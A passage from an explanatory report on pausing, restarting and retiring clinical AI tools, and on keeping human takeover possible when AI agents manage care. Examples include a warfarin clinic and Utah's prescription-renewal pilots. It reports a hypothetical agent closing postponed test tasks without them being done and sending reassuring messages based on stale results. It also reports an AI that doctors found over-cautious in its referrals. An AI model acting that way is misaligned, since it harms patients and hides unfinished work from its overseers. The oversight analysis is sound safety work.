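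Someone who doesn't gain from an early restart should give the final approval. The team that runs the tool has probably spent weeks doing the tool's work by hand and wants the tool back, and the provider wants to keep its customer. Luton's hospital asked a national review team from NHS England to check whether the test method was at fault. Few hospitals can get that kind of help for every tool, but a clinical safety officer from another department could examine the test results and refuse the restart if they aren't good enough.

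### When nobody finds the cause

A hospital can sometimes restart a process without knowing what caused the fault, provided it can limit the harm the fault could do. Suppose reversing the scanner update brings the head-scan software's misses back to one in twenty, but neither company can explain why. The hospital could let the head-scan software sort scans made with the old scanner version and automatically exclude all others. The weakness would remain unexplained, but the hospital would know one condition that triggers it.

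While BHRUT waited for a replacement analyser, it let doctors use the test to monitor patients with established diabetes. They could not diagnose anyone from it alone, and BHRUT suggested measuring fasting glucose instead. This was sensible, because a single false reading can create a diagnosis that lasts for years, while doctors who monitor a patient have earlier results to compare. But a falsely high reading could still lead a doctor to increase the treatment of a patient being monitored.

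A fault that comes and goes is much harder to limit. BHRUT's results were unreliable until March 2024 and then apparently sound until August. A silent run in May might have found nothing wrong. The trust would then have restarted a machine that was about to fail again, as the Therac-25 centre in Tyler did after its first accident. If nobody knows what triggers a fault, the hospital should restart the process only if an independent check would catch each serious error before it reached a patient.

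### When to retire a tool

The work that check requires can help the hospital decide whether to keep the tool. Suppose the hospital will trust the head-scan software only if a radiologist looks at every new scan within ten minutes. That radiologist would find the bleeds in time without the software. The hospital should then retire it, because it would add only expense and another possible source of error.

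Other reasons for retirement are less clear-cut. One recurrence after a repair may be bad luck, but it shows that the people who approved the repair had misunderstood the fault. If a supplier refuses to share its records, the hospital may be unable to judge the next repair. A tool can also become unnecessary if the hospital's ordinary care improves until patients do just as well without it. El Arab and colleagues found that reviews increasingly treat withdrawal as part of managing clinical AI, but hospitals have few examples of how others made the decision.

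Hospitals could often replace the HbA1c analysers because other machines could do the same test. BHRUT planned to move to a new system by September or October 2025, and South Tees had changed its testing provider in June. A hospital may have no replacement for a specialised AI tool. If it has to return to human work permanently, it needs permanent staff, since people who agreed to cover for a few weeks can't do so for years.

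The hospital should keep a retired tool's results, along with the images or samples behind them, because some of its errors may take years to appear. In the United States, when a patient has a serious cervical abnormality or cancer, section 493.1274 requires the laboratory to re-examine her normal cervical smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. If a screening service retires its AI and deletes the records, it won't be able to do the same for a woman whose cancer is found three years later.

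## What changes when AI agents carry out care over many steps?

When a hospital disconnects the head-scan software, every scan is still on the list and radiologists can read them in order. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps and uses other software, is harder to stop without leaving work half done. By the time somebody switches it off, it may have ordered tests, moved appointments and told patients to change their medicines. Suppose an agent told a man on Monday to stop his blood thinner before an operation, and was due to message him on Saturday to start again. If the hospital switches the agent off on Thursday, he will have stopped the drug and won't get the message telling him to restart it.

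### What is left to do when an agent stops

In a hypothetical clinic, an agent manages treatment for 300 people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each has a blood test about every four weeks to measure a value called the INR. Patients may develop a clot if their INR is too low or bleed if it is too high. The agent books the tests, reads the results, messages patients and changes doses within limits that a doctor has approved.

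One Thursday at 2 p.m., a pharmacist finds that a woman has had no test for nine weeks, although the agent's task list shows nothing outstanding for her. Neither the clinic nor the supplier can explain why, so the duty officer suspends the agent. The table shows what is unfinished at that moment.

| What is pending | Number | Who takes it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that nobody has acted on, two of them dangerously high | 9 | Pharmacist | The two high ones within the hour, the others that day |
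| Dose changes that patients have not confirmed | 6 | Nurse, by telephone | Before the evening dose |
| Unanswered messages, one about a nosebleed that won't stop | 14 | Nurse, with the nosebleed going to the doctor on duty | The nosebleed at once, the others that day |
| Patients who stopped warfarin for an operation and need a restart date | 4 | Clinic doctor, with the surgeon | That day |
| Postponed tests with no new date | 11 | Clerk, in an order the pharmacist sets | Next morning |
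| Tests booked for the next seven days | 75 | Pharmacist on the rota, who will read the results | Before the first result arrives |

If each result or message takes five minutes, each dose check or rebooking takes ten, and each restart date takes fifteen, the work in the first five rows takes nearly six hours. After that, for as long as the agent is off, reading 75 results and advising the patients takes twelve and a half hours a week, at ten minutes per result.

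The 11 postponed tests, including the woman's, are the easiest to miss. The agent closed each task when the patient asked to move the test, so staff who work only from its list of open tasks would miss them too. Staff can find them by asking the laboratory which of the 300 patients have had no result for five weeks, then checking which of those patients have no booking.

In its safe state, this agent places no new orders and changes no doses, but the 75 bookings stay in place and patients' messages go to an inbox that somebody reads.

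### When every step looks right

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how such a fault could arise without an obvious mistake. A patient on warfarin with stable INR results is travelling when a test falls due. The agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last INR was in range, and closes the task. A doctor might defend each step, but together they can leave the patient with no reminder, a test nobody is responsible for, and a reassuring message based on an old result. If the patient then starts an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, the INR could rise for weeks before anyone measures it.

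Any of these steps is easy to reverse, since a clerk could rebook the test in a minute, but somebody has to notice first. Liu and Liu therefore separate whether an action is reversible from whether people can still put the patient's care right. Sometimes they can do so even after an irreversible action. Nobody can take back a tablet the patient has swallowed, but if a test the next day shows a high INR, a doctor can still treat it.

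This makes agents hard to monitor by checking a sample of their actions, because an auditor who checked each step separately might find no errors. Counting completed tasks is no better. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark, PatientAgentBench, in which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored 32% to 88% on triage quality. The clinic would learn more from a weekly count of patients who are overdue for a test and have no booking. That number should be close to zero, so a count of 11 would have revealed the fault.

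### A proposal to keep correction possible

In November 2026 Liu and Liu proposed that an agent's authority over a patient's care should depend on whether people could still correct that care in time. They call this recoverability-centred governance.

It relies on a ledger of obligations, which records each outstanding task, its deadline and the person responsible. An entry stays open until somebody verifies that the task has been done, or cancels it with a recorded clinical reason. Handing the task to a colleague does not close the entry, and the colleague has to accept the task. In the warfarin clinic, a postponed test would have stayed on the ledger until a clinician had reviewed a result for the right patient, so the 11 tests would not have disappeared.

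A separate program checks the ledger against laboratory data and other records. The agent can't change this program's thresholds, widen its own permissions or close obligations by itself. The program has to detect an overdue test even when the agent does nothing, and contact a clinician without relying on the agent. Liu and Liu call this independent escalation. They acknowledge that one network failure could still disable both the agent and the program.

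The "recovery margin" is the remaining opportunity to correct a patient's care. It depends on the patient's physical condition, whether staff and tests are available in time, and how reliable the information is. Strength in one of these does not make up for a dangerous gap in another, so a patient who answers every call is still at risk if the last INR is two months old.

The agent's authority should shrink before the margin runs out. Suppose the clinic's protocol allows at most 42 days between tests. A clinician may need one day to accept the case, two to reach the patient, one to get the test done and one to act on the result:

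1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 days.

If a patient has no confirmed test by day 37, the agent loses its authority to postpone the test again or change the dose. It can still contact the patient and make recommendations. If the patient's local laboratory takes blood only on Wednesdays, the test may take seven days to arrange, so the limit has to be day 31.

Liu and Liu describe four levels of authority for an agent: acting freely within the agreed scope, acting under restrictions, only recommending, and leaving everything to people. A serious warning can move the agent straight to the last level. The system should keep its useful functions when the agent loses authority, an approach called graceful degradation, so it continues to track obligations, raise alarms and show the last verified result and dose with their times.

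A human takeover is complete only when a clinician has worked out the patient's situation and accepted responsibility for everything outstanding. Acknowledging an alert is not enough. If nobody accepts the case within a set time, it goes to a backup service. The agent regains its authority only when a person explicitly renews it for a stated scope and period, and a good test result alone does not restore it.

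The scheme resembles a graded response applied to one patient at a time. If the clinic knew that the fault affected only the 11 patients with lost tests, it could restrict the agent for them and leave it running for the other 289. On that Thursday the clinic did not know this, so it was right to suspend the agent for everyone.

Liu and Liu say that their framework is conceptual and that nobody has tested whether it makes patients safer than existing safeguards do. They also warn that it could produce too many escalations, or teach staff to approve requests out of habit. The ledger is the most convincing part, because a hospital needs such a list to stop an agent safely, even if every threshold is wrong. The thresholds are more doubtful. If one patient in ten reached day 37 without a confirmed test, the clinic's pharmacist would have seven or eight extra cases a week. A service with 3,000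 patients would have about 75 a week, and somebody would soon start approving them out of habit.

In *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) argue that hospitals buy AI one department at a time, with separate data feeds and controls. Their architecture puts all the agents on one platform. One layer coordinates them, another turns privacy and AI laws into rules that the software enforces, and a third controls access to patient data.

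The two proposals could work together. Dhar and colleagues' rules could determine whether an agent may open a record or place an order at all, while Liu and Liu ask whether it should keep acting for this patient given what has already happened. A shared platform would also make it easier to restrict several agents at once, though a fault in it could affect them all. The evidence for the platform is thin. Dhar and colleagues, who work for the technology firm Instil-IT, tested a prototype on synthetic data and report simulated savings in turnaround time and paperwork. That kind of simulation can't show whether a nurse could take over from the agents during a busy shift.

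### What agents do in hospitals now

Liu and Liu report that real-world use is at an early stage and that most agents handle administrative work, although some help with diagnosis and treatment. Administrative tasks, such as rebooking a blood test, can still affect a patient's care. The agents are also unreliable at long tasks. In PhysicianBench, a test of 100 multistep tasks in patient-record systems, the best agent succeeded at 46%.

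Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI make treatment decisions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed contracts in October with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools. The new pilots cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) notes that the pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review. For now, doctors must review every acne case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

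### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's longest-running trial of this kind began in January 2026. A company, Doctronic, runs it rather than a hospital, but it is the best available example of a plan to remove the clinician from individual decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software can renew a prescription from a licensed provider for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

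Doctors approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy. They then review renewals after the software has issued them, and later check only a random sample. For the middle phase, Healthesystems says doctors will review all of the next 1,000 renewals, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample. A sample that small could miss rare errors. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, checking 100 renewals would find no dangerous ones more than a third of the time.

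Seven months into the trial, doctors were still approving every renewal, although the state had authorised renewals without prior approval. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor raises the figure to 97%, but this is generous because only recommendations that failed the first review were reviewed again.

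The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician. Doctors thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more cases. That would save time, but each adjustment could also cause the AI to approve cases that need a doctor.

Utah set explicit conditions for human escalation in a separate trial by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software to refer a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects:

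- suicidal thoughts
- severe side effects
- signs of mania
- pregnancy
- a request for human review

Legion also needs more than 98% agreement from doctors on its first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have fallen short of 98% by either count, although the two trials may not define agreement the same way. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass Legion's first test by chance about one time in eight.

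Agreement also has a more basic weakness, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a recent blood test made a drug unsafe and neither the AI nor the doctor saw it, they would agree and both be wrong. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this problem and weighs the advantages of access to health records against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, but a patient's usual doctor can often look up the missing result.

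Nonalgorithmic also gives later figures, which journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. About three months into the trial, the state's office had received no reports of serious incidents, but patients who suffer a side effect may not connect it with a renewal. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

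In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately, pending discussion. According to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, board members had learned of the trial from news reports after it launched. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board. The state office refused, finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The refusal was defensible because doctors were approving every renewal at the time, but it would be harder to defend once renewals go out before anyone has looked at them.

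If the state stopped the trial, patients would have up to 90 days to find another prescriber before their supplies ran out. The new doctor might have little information about them. According to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, the state's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it. A hospital that let an agent renew prescriptions should not accept such a term, because clinicians need the record to take over.

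### Should a hospital have to show that takeover works?

One view is that hospitals should use such agents only where staff have shown that they can take over. Liu and Liu come close to this when they say that an agent's safety case is incomplete without a successful handover test. They suggest interrupting agents both at random times and when patients are most at risk, then measuring how long a clinician takes to accept responsibility and how many outstanding obligations the clinician recognises. Testers would also compare clinicians who have only the patient record with those who also have a structured summary.

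The warfarin clinic could run a small version of the takeover test in an afternoon. That could be enough to reveal a bad handover, but proving a good one would take much longer. If the pharmacist finds all 60 obligations, the true rate of missed obligations could still be as high as 5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the clinic would need about 300 obligations without a miss.

The opposing view is that this standard would deny care to people who have few clinicians. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that staff shortages and cost can keep patients from getting prescriptions renewed. A rural clinic with one pharmacist might fail a takeover test that a large teaching hospital could pass easily, and the clinic's patients would lose the help they arguably need most. Liu and Liu share this concern and say that hospitals should judge restrictions on an agent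 against the care patients could realistically get instead, but that scarcity does not justify unrestricted autonomy.

The conflict is smaller if takeover means making patients safe rather than running the whole service by hand. Suppose the rural pharmacist has only two hours free on the day the agent stops, too little for nearly six hours of work. If the agent had only booked tests, sent reminders and passed on results outside the normal range, the pharmacist would already be handling dose changes and restart dates. The urgent work after a sudden stop would be the two high results and the 14 messages, which take about 80 minutes, and the postponed tests could wait until morning. With the agent limited in this way, all 300 patients would still get reminders and tests, and the pharmacist would spend about three hours a week deciding doses if a quarter of the 75 weekly results were out of range.

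A shortage of clinicians is usually a reason to give an agent less authority, and only sometimes a reason to withhold the agent entirely. The decision is harder where nobody has even those three hours. An agent that changes doses without any backup might still be better than no follow-up, but its supporters would need evidence that it helps. About three months into Utah's Doctronic trial, the state's office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. The service also renews only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, so it does little for people who have never been able to see one.

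A hospital that goes ahead in such a place should tell patients before they join that there may be no clinician available to take over, and what their alternatives are. Some will have no alternative. Liu and Liu hold that if such a patient later withdraws permission, the hospital must stop the actions the patient has refused, even if it has nothing to replace them with.
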